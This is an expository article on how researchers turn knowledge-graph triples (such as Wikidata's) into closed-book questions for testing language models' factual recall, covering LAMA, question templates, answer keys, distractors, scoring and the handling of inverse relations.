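# Questions made from knowledge-graph triples: forward and inverse relations in tests of what language models know

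## Knowledge graphs, triples and closed-book questions

The triple (France, capital, Paris) states a fact as an entity, a relation and a second entity. Removing either entity leaves a question whose answer is the removed entity, such as "What is the capital of France?" or "Which country has Paris as its capital?" Databases called knowledge graphs hold billions of facts in this form, and researchers use them to build large tests of what a language model knows. They write the wording once for each relation and take the names and answers from the database.

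A question that names France and asks for Paris is a forward question, because it follows the direction in which the graph stores the fact. An inverse question reverses that direction, naming Paris and asking for France. Language models often do better on one than on the other, even though both rest on the same fact.

### Triples, graphs and Wikidata

Researchers still disagree about what counts as a knowledge graph. Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graphs*, define it broadly as a graph of data meant to gather and convey knowledge of the real world. Its nodes stand for entities, such as people, cities, festivals or dates, and its edges stand for relations between them. Each edge has a label and a direction, so the French example is an arrow marked "capital" from France to Paris. The entity at the start of the arrow is the head, and the one at the end is the tail. Ji,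 Pan and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Knowledge Graphs*, write a fact as (h, r, t), for head, relation and tail, and define a knowledge graph as a set of entities, a set of relations and a set of such facts.

The parts of a triple also have other names. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model*, the web standard for this kind of data, uses the terms "subject, predicate and object", and most papers on language models follow it. These terms can mislead because they are also used in grammar. In the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", the grammatical subject is Paris, but Paris is the tail of the triple (France, capital, Paris) and therefore its "object".

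A knowledge graph can be incomplete. Hogan and colleagues explain that when information is missing, the graph's builders leave out the edge. A fact can therefore be true even if the graph has no triple for it, so a tester who uses the graph to decide which answers are right could reject a correct one.

The phrase "knowledge graph" goes back at least to 1972, but its present use dates from 2012, when Google announced a product of that name. Wikidata, a free, multilingual knowledge graph, opened in October 2012. Volunteers edit it, and the Wikimedia Foundation, the organisation behind Wikipedia, hosts it. By October 2026 it held more than 123 million entries. Its entities are "items", identified by the letter Q and a number, and its relations are "properties", identified by the letter P and a number. France is Q142, Paris is Q90 and the property "capital" is P36, so the opening triple in Wikidata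 is (Q142, P36, Q90).

Wikidata's identifiers distinguish items that share a name. Two items have the label "Elvis Presley", one for the singer (Q303) and one for the album named after him (Q610926), and their identifiers keep them separate. A question in plain English has only the name, which can be ambiguous. Wikidata also lets a property have several values, so Marie Curie's occupation can be both physicist and chemist. A place should normally have only one capital (P36), but Wikidata flags a second entry rather than blocking it. Editors can add details to a statement, such as the date when it was true.

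### How a model answers without looking anything up

A language model contains no table of triples. It contains parameters, which are numbers (millions or billions of them) that training adjusts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes the first stage of training, pretraining, as predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, with no label to mark any statement as true or false. Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives a text w₁ … wₙ the probability

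p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the chance of the next token given everything before it. Faced with "The capital of France is", the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and if training has gone well "Paris" comes out on top. For a longer answer it adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the step.

How a model gets from the prompt to the answer is only partly understood. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, summarise an influential account in three stages. The model first adds attributes of France to its internal representation of "France". It then carries information about the relation to the last position in the prompt, where it finally extracts the attribute that fits. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs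 Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, examined the first stage in two open models of about eight billion parameters, with prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They searched for the smallest set of layers that still produced the right answer. For most facts, that set had more than one layer and often skipped layers in between. Most facts also had at least one other set that worked. They conclude that storage and retrieval are "far from being well understood". Both groups supplied the head and the relation and had the model produce the tail, so their findings concern forward questions.

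Niwa and colleagues studied facts that a triple without a date cannot settle. For example, the correct completion of "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is Real Madrid in 2010 but Juventus in 2020. In four open models, they found that the year changes the model's representation of the player, and that information from the year also passes directly to the last position in the prompt. A test made from triples therefore has to either date its questions or avoid relations that change over time.

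A closed-book question is one that a model must answer from its parameters alone, without documents or search. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) used the term in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, by analogy with an exam in which students can't look things up and must memorise the material beforehand. They trained versions of T5, a Google model, to answer such questions, and larger versions did better. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the score rose from 29.1% for a model with 220 million parameters to 50.1% for one with 11 billion.

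They also checked 150 answers that automatic scoring had rejected on another question set, Natural Questions. Only 62% were actually wrong, so a closed-book score depends on the answer key as well as on the model. Twenty differed from the expected answer only in phrasing, another twenty were correct but missing from the list of accepted answers, and seventeen were for questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or the article in question. For example, one question asked where the United States launches space shuttles from. The only accepted answer was "florida", and the model's answer was a launch pad at the Kennedy Space Center.

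There is fairly direct evidence that such questions draw on what a model learned in training. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary models with models trained on anonymised text. On closed-book questions from LAMA, a test built largely from triples, a Llama model with three billion parameters scored 40.3% after ordinary training and 3.8% after training on anonymised text. Some of the gap may arise because a model that has seen few real names could also be less inclined to produce one. Still, a gap of that size would be hard to explain if the wording of the questions gave most of the answers away.

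Closed-book testing is still common, although chatbots can now usually search the web and testers have to turn that off. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), with 1,000 questions, and the parametric part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), with 2,104, both measure recall without tools. The FACTS questions were chosen based on what users want to know, without using a knowledge graph. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) also gives the model only the question, but accepts that some questions have several verified answers. It distinguishes complete recall, where the model gives all of those answers, from partial recall, where it gives only some. Both require that the model give no wrong answers.

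### The LAMA probe

A probe is a set of questions that tests what a model already knows. The LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis) probe brought triples into research on language models. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* to find out whether a language model could stand in for a database of facts. Building such a database from text took a chain of programs to find names, match them to entities and extract relations, and each program could pass its errors on to the next. A model could be asked to fill in "Dante was born in ___" without any of these programs.

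They drew on four sources. The last column gives the share of blanks for which BERT-large, the best model they tested, ranked the right word first.

| Source in LAMA | What it holds | Facts tested | Relations | BERT-large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google-RE | birthplaces, birth dates and places of death from Wikipedia | 5,527 | 3 | 10.5% |
| T-REx | Wikidata triples, matched to Wikipedia text | 34,039 | 41 | 32.3% |
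| ConceptNet | common-sense relations between concepts | 11,458 | 16 | 19.2% |
| SQuAD | questions about Wikipedia articles | 305 | none | 17.4% |

Later work mostly used only the T-REx part. For each of its 41 relations, Petroni and colleagues used at most 1,000 triples and wrote one template by hand, a sentence with gaps for the head and the tail. They made a cloze statement by filling in the head and leaving the tail blank. Every model ranked the same list of about 21,000 candidate words for the blank. If a triple's head and relation had other valid tails in the data, the researchers removed those from the ranking so that another correct answer would not push the expected one down.

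Their definition of knowing rests on this design: a model knows a fact (subject, relation, object) if it can predict the missing object in a cloze sentence that expresses the fact. The definition concerns the model's behaviour and leaves open how it arrives at the word. They noted that BERT might have learned which names tend to occur together without understanding the sentences. They also found that results for some relations improved or worsened with a different template, and concluded that the scores were a lower bound on what the models knew.

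The results were striking for 2019. BERT-large averaged 32.3% on the Wikidata triples, close to the 33.8% of a purpose-built extraction system that was given the relevant sentences and generous help in matching names. Always guessing the most frequent answer for each relation would have scored 22.0%. BERT-large's accuracy varied widely between types of relation. It scored 74.5% where each head has one tail and each tail one head, 34.2% where many heads share a tail, and 24.3% where both sides can have many partners.

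In LAMA, Petroni and colleagues chose to query only the object, or tail, of each triple. They left out relations because a relation usually takes several words and people can word it in many ways. They noted only briefly that one could also query subjects by adding reverse relations, such as "contains" and "contained-by".

LAMA had in effect already done this for one pair of relations. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024), a later probe, lists both P36 ("has capital") and P1376 ("capital of") among LAMA's relations. The template for P1376 yields "Paris is the capital of ___", where the missing word is the country. In LAMA's terms that blank is still a tail, because Wikidata can store the fact a second time as (Paris, capital of, France). The sentence is therefore a forward question about that triple and an inverse question about (France, has capital, Paris). LAMA had only two one-to-one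 relations, and the two papers between them give "capital of" and "has capital" as examples. The 74.5% is therefore an average over both directions and doesn't show whether BERT did worse on one of them.

LAMA is now outdated in most respects. BERT-large had 340 million parameters and filled in single blanks, whereas current models write answers of any length. Even then, the restriction to one-token answers excluded many names. Wiland and colleagues found that one common version of BERT splits 32% of the names of 194 United Nations member states into several tokens. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, splits 88%. In their own probe, they avoid the problem by writing out a full sentence for each possible answer and checking which one the model assigns the highest probability.

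Recent papers still make questions from knowledge-graph triples. *SWORD* (2026) takes triples from Wikidata, makes false ones by exchanging heads or tails, turns both kinds into sentences in eight languages and asks the model which are true. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) uses LAMA's Wikidata triples but keeps only eight relations, all many-to-one, so that each question has one right answer. This works because the questions ask for the tail. For example, a question about a person's native language has one answer, while a question that asks for a native speaker of a given language has as many answers as the language has native speakers.

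### What changes with the direction

When a tester asks for the head of a triple instead of the tail, the number of right answers can change, and the wording changes too. "Dante was born in ___" becomes "Who was born in Florence?", where the verb needs a new subject. Other relations have no everyday phrase for the opposite direction, so the tester has to invent one.

How often a model succeeds can also depend on the direction of the question. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) took facts from Wikipedia and kept only questions with a single answer. Among the facts that GPT-5 could reproduce in their original context, it recalled 82.9% when asked for the entity mentioned second in the source text and 74% when asked for the one mentioned first, answering without reasoning both times. Direction here means order of mention in an article, which may differ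 from the direction in which a graph would store the same fact.

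## How a triple becomes a question with an answer key

Hiding one entity of a triple is easy, but the tester also needs a sentence that asks only for that entity, a list of acceptable answers and, for some formats, wrong answers to present with the right one. Researchers start from triples because the graph can supply most of this. But a mistake in any of it can make it look as if the model doesn't know a fact.

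### What the graph supplies

In *Systematic Assessment of Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2023) could make questions from four graphs, including one biological and one medical, without specialists to write them, because each triple already contains the answer. They assumed that the graphs were complete, which they list as a limitation.

The assumption can matter a great deal. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's answers with Wikidata's records for 1,527 philosophers born between 1800 and 1850. Of the death dates the model gave, 73.1% matched neither Wikidata nor DBpedia, a graph extracted from Wikipedia. DBpedia matched only 7 of the 794 dates that disagreed with Wikidata. Many of the others are probably wrong, but we can't tell from a mismatch alone whether a date is false or is true but missing from both graphs.

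A graph also stores types and alternative names for its entities. *Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that DBpedia links Barack Obama to the type Person and Hawaii to the type Place. These types are enough to choose between "who" and "where", although some DBpedia entities have no type. Alternative names help when a label is ambiguous. *KGLens* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2023) adds one to the question so that the model can tell Waterloo in Ontario from Waterloo in Iowa. The same procedure also produces unhelpful additions, such as "Tonga (also known as TO)".

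Testers can choose facts by topic. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wang, 2024) describes FactChecker, a program whose user can ask for emperors and receive the triples of everyone with that occupation. Zheng and colleagues built separate graphs for 16 countries, the 30 teams of the NBA basketball league and films released after 2015. They favoured well-known entities, those with names in many languages, frequent mentions and at least one alias. A good score on such a selection is little evidence that a model knows obscure facts.

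According to Liu and colleagues, random selection has its own bias because it can favour popular subjects with many connections. In *KGQuiz*, Bai, Tan and colleagues (2023) tested whether the selection method affected models' scores. They drew questions from the common-sense graph ConceptNet in three ways: at random, in proportion to the relations in the graph, and in proportion to clusters of similar entities. The scores hardly changed. This is reassuring for random selection from that graph, but the test didn't cover filters that deliberately remove obscure entities.

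Triples can also be chained. From (Michelle Obama, spouse, Barack Obama) and (Barack Obama, educated at, Harvard University), FactChecker forms "Where was Michelle Obama's spouse educated at?" Each link can add more correct answers. Barack Obama also studied at Columbia University, so "Columbia" is also correct. The time needed to check all the branches grows exponentially with the length of the chain, and Wang used two-step chains only for yes/no and multiple-choice questions. A wrong reply to a chained question also doesn't show which of the two facts the model lacked.

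### One triple, step by step

Wang explains FactChecker with the triple (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). *Identifying the Achilles' Heel* (2024) uses the same example to explain HalluHunter, a later version of FactChecker. Both programs get their triples from Wikidata.

The tester first queries the graph, usually in SPARQL, a query language for graph data. A query fixes some parts of a triple and leaves the others open. Zheng and colleagues use one query to collect the triples with a given head and another to collect those with a given tail. Either query could find the example triple, starting from the USA or from Washington. The researchers begin with entities chosen by hand and follow edges at random for three steps.

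Many of the triples retrieved from a knowledge graph make poor questions. Zheng and colleagues keep a triple only if its entities and relation all have English labels and descriptions. They then drop relations that are too common or too dull to ask about, such as "member of". In their country graph, this removed 9,441 triples and left 7,844. Liu and colleagues delete DBpedia entries that represent a period in someone's career, such as "Kathy Greenlee Tenure 1". *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), which also starts from Wikidata, uses only facts from 1800 to 2023 so that they are likely to be in the models' training data.

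For questions with an open answer, FactChecker also filters triples by counting the edges with the same label that leave the head. The USA has one edge labelled "capital", so the example passes. The triple (China, city, Shanghai) fails because China has many cities.

Next the tester chooses which entity to hide. Luo, Zheng, Bai and their colleagues all hide the tail in questions of this kind. FactChecker can hide the tail or the head, and its rules produce "What is the capital of USA?" or "Which country's capital is Washington D.C.?" When it hides the head, a filter that keeps only questions with one answer has to count the capital edges that arrive at Washington D.C. instead of those that leave the USA.

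The answer key starts with the hidden entity and its aliases. If the graph has several right answers, the tester can include them all. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* replaces the single tail with a set, so a triple becomes (s, r, O) with O = {o₁, …, oₖ}. For the Nobel Prize in Physics in a given year, O holds all that year's laureates. Zheng and colleagues also accept every matching tail in the graph, and tell the model to list as many answers as it can.

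Replies are hard to score because two right answers, such as "the United Kingdom" and "Great Britain", can have few letters in common. Luo and colleagues accept a reply if it contains a listed answer or if a listed answer contains it. Wang compared five other methods on 500 replies, of which three annotators had judged 238 to be wrong. He chose a method that turns the reply and the answer into lists of numbers and measures how close they are. It caught 97.9% of the wrong replies, but only 78.2% of the replies it rejected were wrong. Asking ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) whether the reply and the answer matched caught only 65.5% of the wrong replies, but rejected no correct ones.

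The choice between these methods can change a score more than the choice of model. The annotators judged 52% of the 500 replies correct. Based on Wang's figures, his preferred method would have given about 40%, and ChatGPT as the judge about 69%. A stronger judge narrows the gap. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4, which agreed with human annotators 96% of the time. Even then, someone has to decide how exact an answer must be. For example, Bai and colleagues' method accepts "Tokyo, Japan" where the graph has "Shibuya, Tokyo".

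Replies such as "I don't know" need a rule too. HalluHunter counts them as wrong. Luo and colleagues instead calculate two figures,

precision = correct / (correct + incorrect)

recall = correct / (correct + incorrect + abstained),

and combine them into F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A model that answers only when it is sure gets high precision and low recall. Liu and colleagues met an extreme case in Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, which replied "I don't know" to 3,536 of 4,000 statements. It scored 0.993 on a measure that credits this reply and 0.006 on one that doesn't.

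### Templates, grammar rules and model-written questions

The wording can come from a template, from rules of grammar, or from a language model that sees the triple.

Templates save the most labour. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 draft one statement for each relation in DBpedia from a few sample triples, then corrected the drafts by hand. This meant checking 633 relations instead of 16.9 million triples. But one bad template spoils every question made from it. Their template for the relation "starring" reads "{head} is a character in a movie or play {tail}", but in DBpedia the head is normally the film and the tail an actor. For *Titanic*, the template would produce "Titanic is a character in a movie or play Leonardo DiCaprio". This template appears to have survived the check by hand, and the relation has 540,937 triples, about 3% of the graph.

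*Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models* (2025) still uses a template for each relation, such as "{SUB} is the son of {OBJ}", and adds a date when the fact depends on one. Bai and colleagues joined the names in the triple instead of using templates. This produces prompts like "Rosemary Sutcliff has won prize", which are understandable but unnatural.

FactChecker builds its questions by rule, according to the relation's part of speech. If the relation is a noun, such as "capital", the program puts a form of "to be" in front and gets "Is Washington D.C. the capital of the USA?" It uses other patterns for verbs and passive forms. It chooses "who", "where", "what" or "which country" based on the type of the hidden entity. These rules work for relations that nobody has seen before, but the program also applies them where English needs different wording. From (Donald Trump, child, Ivanka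 Trump), it produces "Who is the child of Donald Trump?", which implies that he has only one child.

Wang tried two ways to correct the questions' grammar. An automatic grammar checker discarded about half of all the questions, including many good ones. Having ChatGPT rephrase the questions worked better and repaired all 48 that contained errors. FactChecker therefore uses a language model, but only to rephrase questions whose content the rules have already set.

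Other researchers have a model write the whole question. Zheng and colleagues show GPT-4 some worked examples and tell it to write a question that the tail answers, without naming the tail. The resulting questions read naturally but can include information that the triple doesn't contain. One of the worked examples asks for the birthplace of "the legendary Swedish king Jorund", where the triple has only the name. The extra words identify the man but also hint at where he was born.

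A model can also write questions about relations too unusual for anyone to have prepared a template. In *ThinkEval* (2025), the triple (Hermione Granger, taught Ancient Runes by, Bathsheda Babbling) becomes "Who teaches Ancient Runes to Hermione Granger?" For *WikiVQABench* (2026), a test about pictures, a model receives an image caption and a set of Wikidata triples written as sentences, then writes the question, the right answer and three wrong ones.

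Two groups had people check samples of such questions.

| How the wording was made | Checked by | What the annotators judged | Faulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammar rules | Wang | does it keep the intended meaning? | 1.5% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Wang | does it match the triple and the instructions? | 13% (26 of 200) |
| GPT-4, wh-questions | Zheng and colleagues | is it clear what the question asks? | 0.7% |
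| GPT-4, yes/no questions | Zheng and colleagues | is it clear what the question asks? | 4% |

The low rates for GPT-4 don't show that it outperforms the rules or solved the problem Wang found, because a question can be clear and still ask for something other than what the triple states. If a model turned (France, capital, Paris) into "What is the largest city in France?", annotators who judged only clarity would accept it. Wang's comparison also used an older model and untuned instructions, so 13% is a poor guide to current models.

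The choice may matter less for average scores than these rates suggest. Luo and colleagues tested the same models on true/false statements made from templates and on others written by GPT-3.5. ChatGPT's precision was 77.0% on the template statements and 77.4% on the GPT-3.5 statements. The other models that could follow the instructions also had fairly similar results on both. But two sets of questions can have similar averages and still fail on different facts, which matters when comparing two questions about one triple.

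### Question formats

The same triple can be made into a question in several formats, which differ in how much of the answer they show the model and how well it can score by guessing.

| Format | Example | Score from blind guessing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloze | The capital of the USA is ___ | close to 0 |
| Wh-question | What is the capital of the USA? | close to 0 |
| Yes/no or true/false | Is Washington D.C. the capital of the USA? | 50%, if half the answers are "yes" |
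| Multiple choice | What is the capital of the USA? (with four options) | 25% |

Cloze statements and wh-questions test recall, while the other two formats test recognition. Cloze statements worked well for BERT but work poorly for chatbots. Luo and colleagues found that most of their models declined to fill in the blank or copied the marker that stood for it. When ChatGPT gave short answers about births and deaths, its precision was 5.1% on cloze statements from templates, 2.5% on cloze statements written by GPT-3.5, and 19.6% on wh-questions. The facts all came from the same source, so most of the difference must come from how the model handled the task.

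Wh-questions are closest to what people type into a chatbot, but they work badly when a relation has hundreds of right answers. Zheng and colleagues therefore ask one only if fewer than ten edges leave the entity, and otherwise ask a yes/no question. FactChecker likewise uses wh-questions only for triples with a single answer. In both cases, the formats cover different facts. A lower score on wh-questions may therefore be due to the format, the selection of facts or the scoring of free text, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

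Multiple choice avoids the problem of matching replies to the answer key, since the reply is a letter. But its difficulty depends on which options are offered and how many. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model must pick Hawaii as Barack Obama's birthplace, either from a list with Chicago, New York and Los Angeles or from one with China, Japan and Russia. Knowing that Obama is American is enough to answer the second version. Bai and colleagues varied the number of options from two to ten for two OpenAI models, and accuracy fell as the number grew.

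Yes/no questions made from triples alone all have the answer "yes", so a model that agreed with everything would score 100%. If a share p of the questions has the answer "yes", a model that always says "yes" scores p and one that always says "no" scores 1 − p. These scores are equal only when p = ½, and both are then no better than chance. Luo, Zheng and their colleagues therefore use equal numbers of true and false statements, as Wang does in FactChecker.

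Balance removes the reward for always agreeing, but it still gives such a model half marks. Zheng and colleagues caught a model that denied that people in Tonga drive on the right and also denied that they drive on the left. Scored one at a time, those replies earn 50%. Liu and colleagues use a stricter measure that takes a true statement together with the false ones made from it:

score = max(0, F − average of F′).

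For correctness, F is 1 if the model accepts the true statement and 0 otherwise, and F′ is 1 for each false statement it fails to reject. A model that always says "true" gets 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always says "false" gets 0 − 0 = 0. A model gets full marks only if it accepts the fact and rejects all the alternatives.

### Finding wrong answers that are really wrong

False statements and multiple-choice questions both need a plausible wrong answer. Drawing an entity at random from the whole graph usually gives an absurd one. Rejecting "The capital of the USA is penicillin", for example, requires no knowledge of capitals.

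Drawing the wrong answer from the same relation is better. For a false statement about the capital of the USA, FactChecker looks for other edges labelled "capital" and may find London. But a relation can have several true answers for one head. Barack Obama, for example, attended both Columbia University and Harvard Law School. If a tester starts from the Columbia triple and draws a wrong answer from everything that appears after "educated at", they may get Harvard Law School, and the answer key will then mark a true statement as false.

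Zheng and colleagues prevent this by subtraction. For each relation r they collect C(r), the set of all its candidate answers. For each head h they collect T(h, r), the set of answers that are true for that head. The wrong answer x then comes from what is left:

x ∈ C(r) − T(h, r).

In the example, C contains every place of education, T contains Columbia and Harvard Law School, and the program draws from the rest of C. When the hidden entity is the head, the same rule uses the relation's heads instead of its tails. Zheng and colleagues build both sets from all of Wikidata, even when the test covers only a small part of it. FactChecker also leaves out entities that the graph connects to the original head, but it uses only the graph built for the chosen topic. Neither method can exclude a true answer that is missing from its source.

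Bai and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the wrong entity. In order of increasing difficulty for two OpenAI models, these were:

- an entity with no connection to the head;
- the candidate most similar in meaning to the right answer, out of a random set with no connection to the head;
- an entity that occurs with the same relation;
- an entity directly connected to the head.

The two harder methods are also riskier because, as Bai and colleagues define them, neither removes the head's other true answers. They checked 20 examples of each method by hand and found that all were false. But these samples are small enough that, if one example in ten were actually true, a sample of 20 would still contain no true ones about 12% of the time.

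Drawing the wrong options from the same relation doesn't guarantee a hard question either. For "Who is a child of Donald Trump?", HalluHunter offers Ivanka Trump, Malia Obama, Chelsea Clinton and Jennifer Gates. All four are children of famous people, but a model can pick the right one from the surname alone.

### Testing millions of facts

Templates and automatic wrong answers make it possible to write more questions in almost no time, but the model takes much longer to answer them. The version of DBpedia that Liu and colleagues use has 4.9 million entities and 16.9 million triples. Llama 2 70B took about eleven seconds to write a one-sentence reply on four graphics processors. At that speed, asking about each true triple once would take about six years.

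GraphEval avoids having the model write a reply to every statement. It collects the model's answers to 4,000 statements, half of them true and half false, and uses most of these answers to train a small network called the judge model. The judge uses the numbers the language model computes internally as it reads a statement to predict whether the reply would be "true", "false" or "I don't know". It handled about 118 statements per second on one processor, which reduces the six years to about 40 hours.

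The result is an estimate of uneven quality. The judge's predictions matched the replies of the three Llama 2 models with F1 scores between 0.85 and 0.93. This is less impressive for the largest model, which said "I don't know" so often that a judge that always predicted that reply would have been right 88% of the time. The method also needs access to a model's internal numbers, which companies seldom give for their commercial models.

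Zheng and colleagues save time by asking fewer questions. They give each triple j an unknown probability θⱼ that the model will get it wrong, and describe their uncertainty about it with a beta distribution:

θⱼ ~ Beta(αⱼ, βⱼ).

α and β both start at 1. Each wrong reply adds to α and each right one to β, and replies about neighbouring triples also count. In every round, the program draws a value of θ for each triple and asks about the triples with the highest values, so it returns to facts the model has got wrong but still tries some it has little evidence about. In a simulation on the basketball graph, this method located the hardest facts as accurately as four and a half passes through the whole graph, with 65% of the computation.

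HalluHunter uses a similar idea. After a wrong reply, it looks for triples whose heads resemble the one in the missed question, and it sometimes returns to relations on which the model has done badly. Over five such rounds, accuracy on yes/no questions about the humanities fell from 84.4% to 65.8% for the same model, GPT-4o, because the selection of questions changed. Scores from a search for errors help find weak spots, but they don't estimate what share of the graph a model knows. The first round, which uses randomly chosen triples, is the better guide to that share.

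Some recent work has the model write the triples instead. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), models receive the name of an entity and produce facts about it as triples. Mistral Large gave about 19 for each of 500 entities. This test isn't limited to the facts in a graph, but it covers only the facts the model mentions. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for triples instead of ordinary text, precision rose from 77% to 91%, while the share of the graph's facts that it mentioned fell from 58% to 37%. A model may know a fact and leave it out, so testing whether it knows a particular triple still requires a question about that triple.

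## What the inverse of a relation is and how graphs store it

"Capital of" is the inverse relation of "capital", so (France, capital, Paris) and (Paris, capital of, France) express the same fact. Some graphs contain only one of these triples and others contain both. If a graph contains both, a tester who overlooks one of them can give away answers.

### Inverse, symmetric and opposite relations

Logicians treat a relation R as a set of ordered pairs. "Capital", for example, is the set that contains (France, Paris), (Japan, Tokyo) and every other pair of a country and its capital. Its inverse, R⁻¹, contains the same pairs in reverse order:

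R⁻¹ = {(y, x) : (x, y) ∈ R}.

*Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (Efeoglu and Paschke, 2026) gives an equivalent definition. Every relation therefore has exactly one inverse, even if that inverse has no name. The questions (?, r, t) and (t, r⁻¹, ?) also have the same answers, so a tester can build the answer key for an inverse question from the triples already in the graph.

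A relation is symmetric if R⁻¹ = R. "Spouse" is the usual example, and Martin and Patel-Schneider (2020), in *A Logical Approach to Representing Constraints in Wikidata*, write it as a rule:

spouse(x, y) → spouse(y, x).

Comparing forward and inverse questions makes little sense for a symmetric relation such as "spouse". "Who is Marie Curie's spouse?" and "Who is Pierre Curie's spouse?" have the same wording apart from the name, and which one is the forward question depends only on which triple the tester drew. "Father" is asymmetric, because if x is the father of y, y can't be the father of x. "Cites" is neither symmetric nor asymmetric, because a researcher can cite a colleague who may or may not cite her back.

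Swapping the two names without changing the relation preserves the truth only if the relation is symmetric. Swapping the names in (France, capital, Paris) gives (Paris, capital, France), which would mean that the capital of Paris is France. Efeoglu and Paschke point out that some earlier tests of direction used only swaps of this kind. In one dataset, the labels Member-Collection(e1,e2) and Member-Collection(e2,e1) have the same name, and the order in brackets shows which entity is the member. For a given pair of entities, these labels are conflicting claims, whereas "parent" and "child", read in opposite directions, express the same fact.

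People also confuse inverses with opposites. CityGraph's *inverse property (P1696)*, a copy of the Wikidata entry for linking a relation to its inverse, lists "antonym" and "opposite property" among its alternative names. The two are easy to confuse because some pairs, such as "older than" and "younger than", are both opposites and inverses. But "ally of" and "enemy of" are opposites, and each is its own inverse. Similarly, the inverse of "likes" is "is liked by", not "dislikes".

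### Fathers, children and native speakers

Family relations show why the exact definition matters. In Wikidata's terms, (Irène Joliot-Curie, father, Pierre Curie) is a triple, so the inverse of "father" contains the pair (Pierre Curie, Irène Joliot-Curie). The relation "child" contains that pair too, but it also contains (Marie Curie, Irène Joliot-Curie). In symbols,

father⁻¹ ⊂ child, but father⁻¹ ≠ child.

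The inference works in only one direction. If Pierre is Irène's father, Irène is his child, but if Irène is someone's child, that person may be her mother. A tester who turned (Marie Curie, child, Irène Joliot-Curie) into "Who is Irène Joliot-Curie's father?" would list Marie Curie as the answer. The exact inverse of "child" is "parent".

Efeoglu and Paschke still pair "child" with "father" and "mother", and state that they don't require strict logical equivalence. This pairing can work in a test where a sentence makes the parent's sex clear, but using it as a rule to create facts risks errors. *Create condition for properties to declare inverse relationship properties*, a request on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikimedia's contributors report problems, proposes that Wikidata add "Y, mother, X" whenever someone enters "X, child, Y". Applied to every such entry, this rule would wrongly list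 Pierre Curie as his daughter's mother.

The label "child" can also mislead because it doesn't show which entity is the child. Efeoglu and Paschke ask for the relation from Aage Bohr to his father, Niels Bohr, and their answer key has "child". That is correct if the label is read as "Aage is the child of Niels". But Wikidata's description, which they include in some versions of the question, defines "child" as a relation from parent to child, so the answer should be "father".

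The inverse of "native language" leads from a language to everyone who grew up speaking it. This relation has no common name, so an editor would have to invent one, such as "has native speaker". Toutanova and Chen, in *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference*, similarly describe the inverse of "nationality" as "people of nationality". An awkward name makes it harder to write a natural question in English, but the inverse's set of pairs is just as well defined.

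### One stored direction or two

The direction a graph stores is a convention. Its designers could have chosen "capital of" instead of "capital" and recorded the same facts. Tsouloucha and Doerr (2024) discussed this for the CIDOC CRM, a standard for describing museum collections and other cultural heritage. Tsouloucha proposed defining inverses for several relations that lacked them. Doerr replied that inverse properties are "an artefact of RDF encoding" (RDF is the web standard for triples). In his view, every property already works in both directions, and a missing inverse label doesn't mean the inverse is undefined. He thought people only need to decide whether the label would be useful in a graph or as the starting point of a query.

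Query languages support his view, because a user can search for the head of (?, capital, Paris) without a relation called "capital of". Semantic MediaWiki's *Inverse Properties*, the manual for an add-on that stores data in wiki pages, describes a shortcut in which a minus sign before "Has country" retrieves the cities that point to a country.

OWL, a web standard for defining the terms used in a graph, lets a modeller either leave an inverse unnamed or give it a name. Semantic Arts' *Inverse Property* explains both options with the relation hasParent. The modeller can write inverse(hasParent), or use OWL's inverseOf to declare that hasChild is the inverse. With that declaration, software that applies OWL's rules can derive (Joan, hasChild, Michael) from (Michael, hasParent, Joan).

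Wikidata has similar declarations, but they don't produce new facts. Editors can link a property to its inverse and add an inverse constraint, under which the item at the end of a triple should refer back to the first item. If that reverse statement is missing, someone has to add it. *Formalizing and validating Wikidata's property constraints using SHACL and SPARQL* explains that Wikidata makes no commitment to OWL's logic. Wikidata's constraints help editors find errors and can have exceptions.

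Editors often enter a statement without its inverse. Martin and Patel-Schneider report that in June 2020 Wikidata had more than 3,800 "spouse" statements without a matching statement in the other direction, for items ranging from Roman gods to politicians. *Wikidata on MARS* (2020) concludes that finding someone's spouse reliably takes two queries, one in each direction. A tester who runs only one could reject a correct answer that the graph contains.

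The gaps vary widely between relations. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (2021) found violations in only 1.9% of cases where an inverse was mandatory. But the inverses of "stepparent" and "has natural reservoir", which links a pathogen to the species that harbour it, were missing almost every time. A program could easily fill these gaps, but it would also copy any errors in the original statements.

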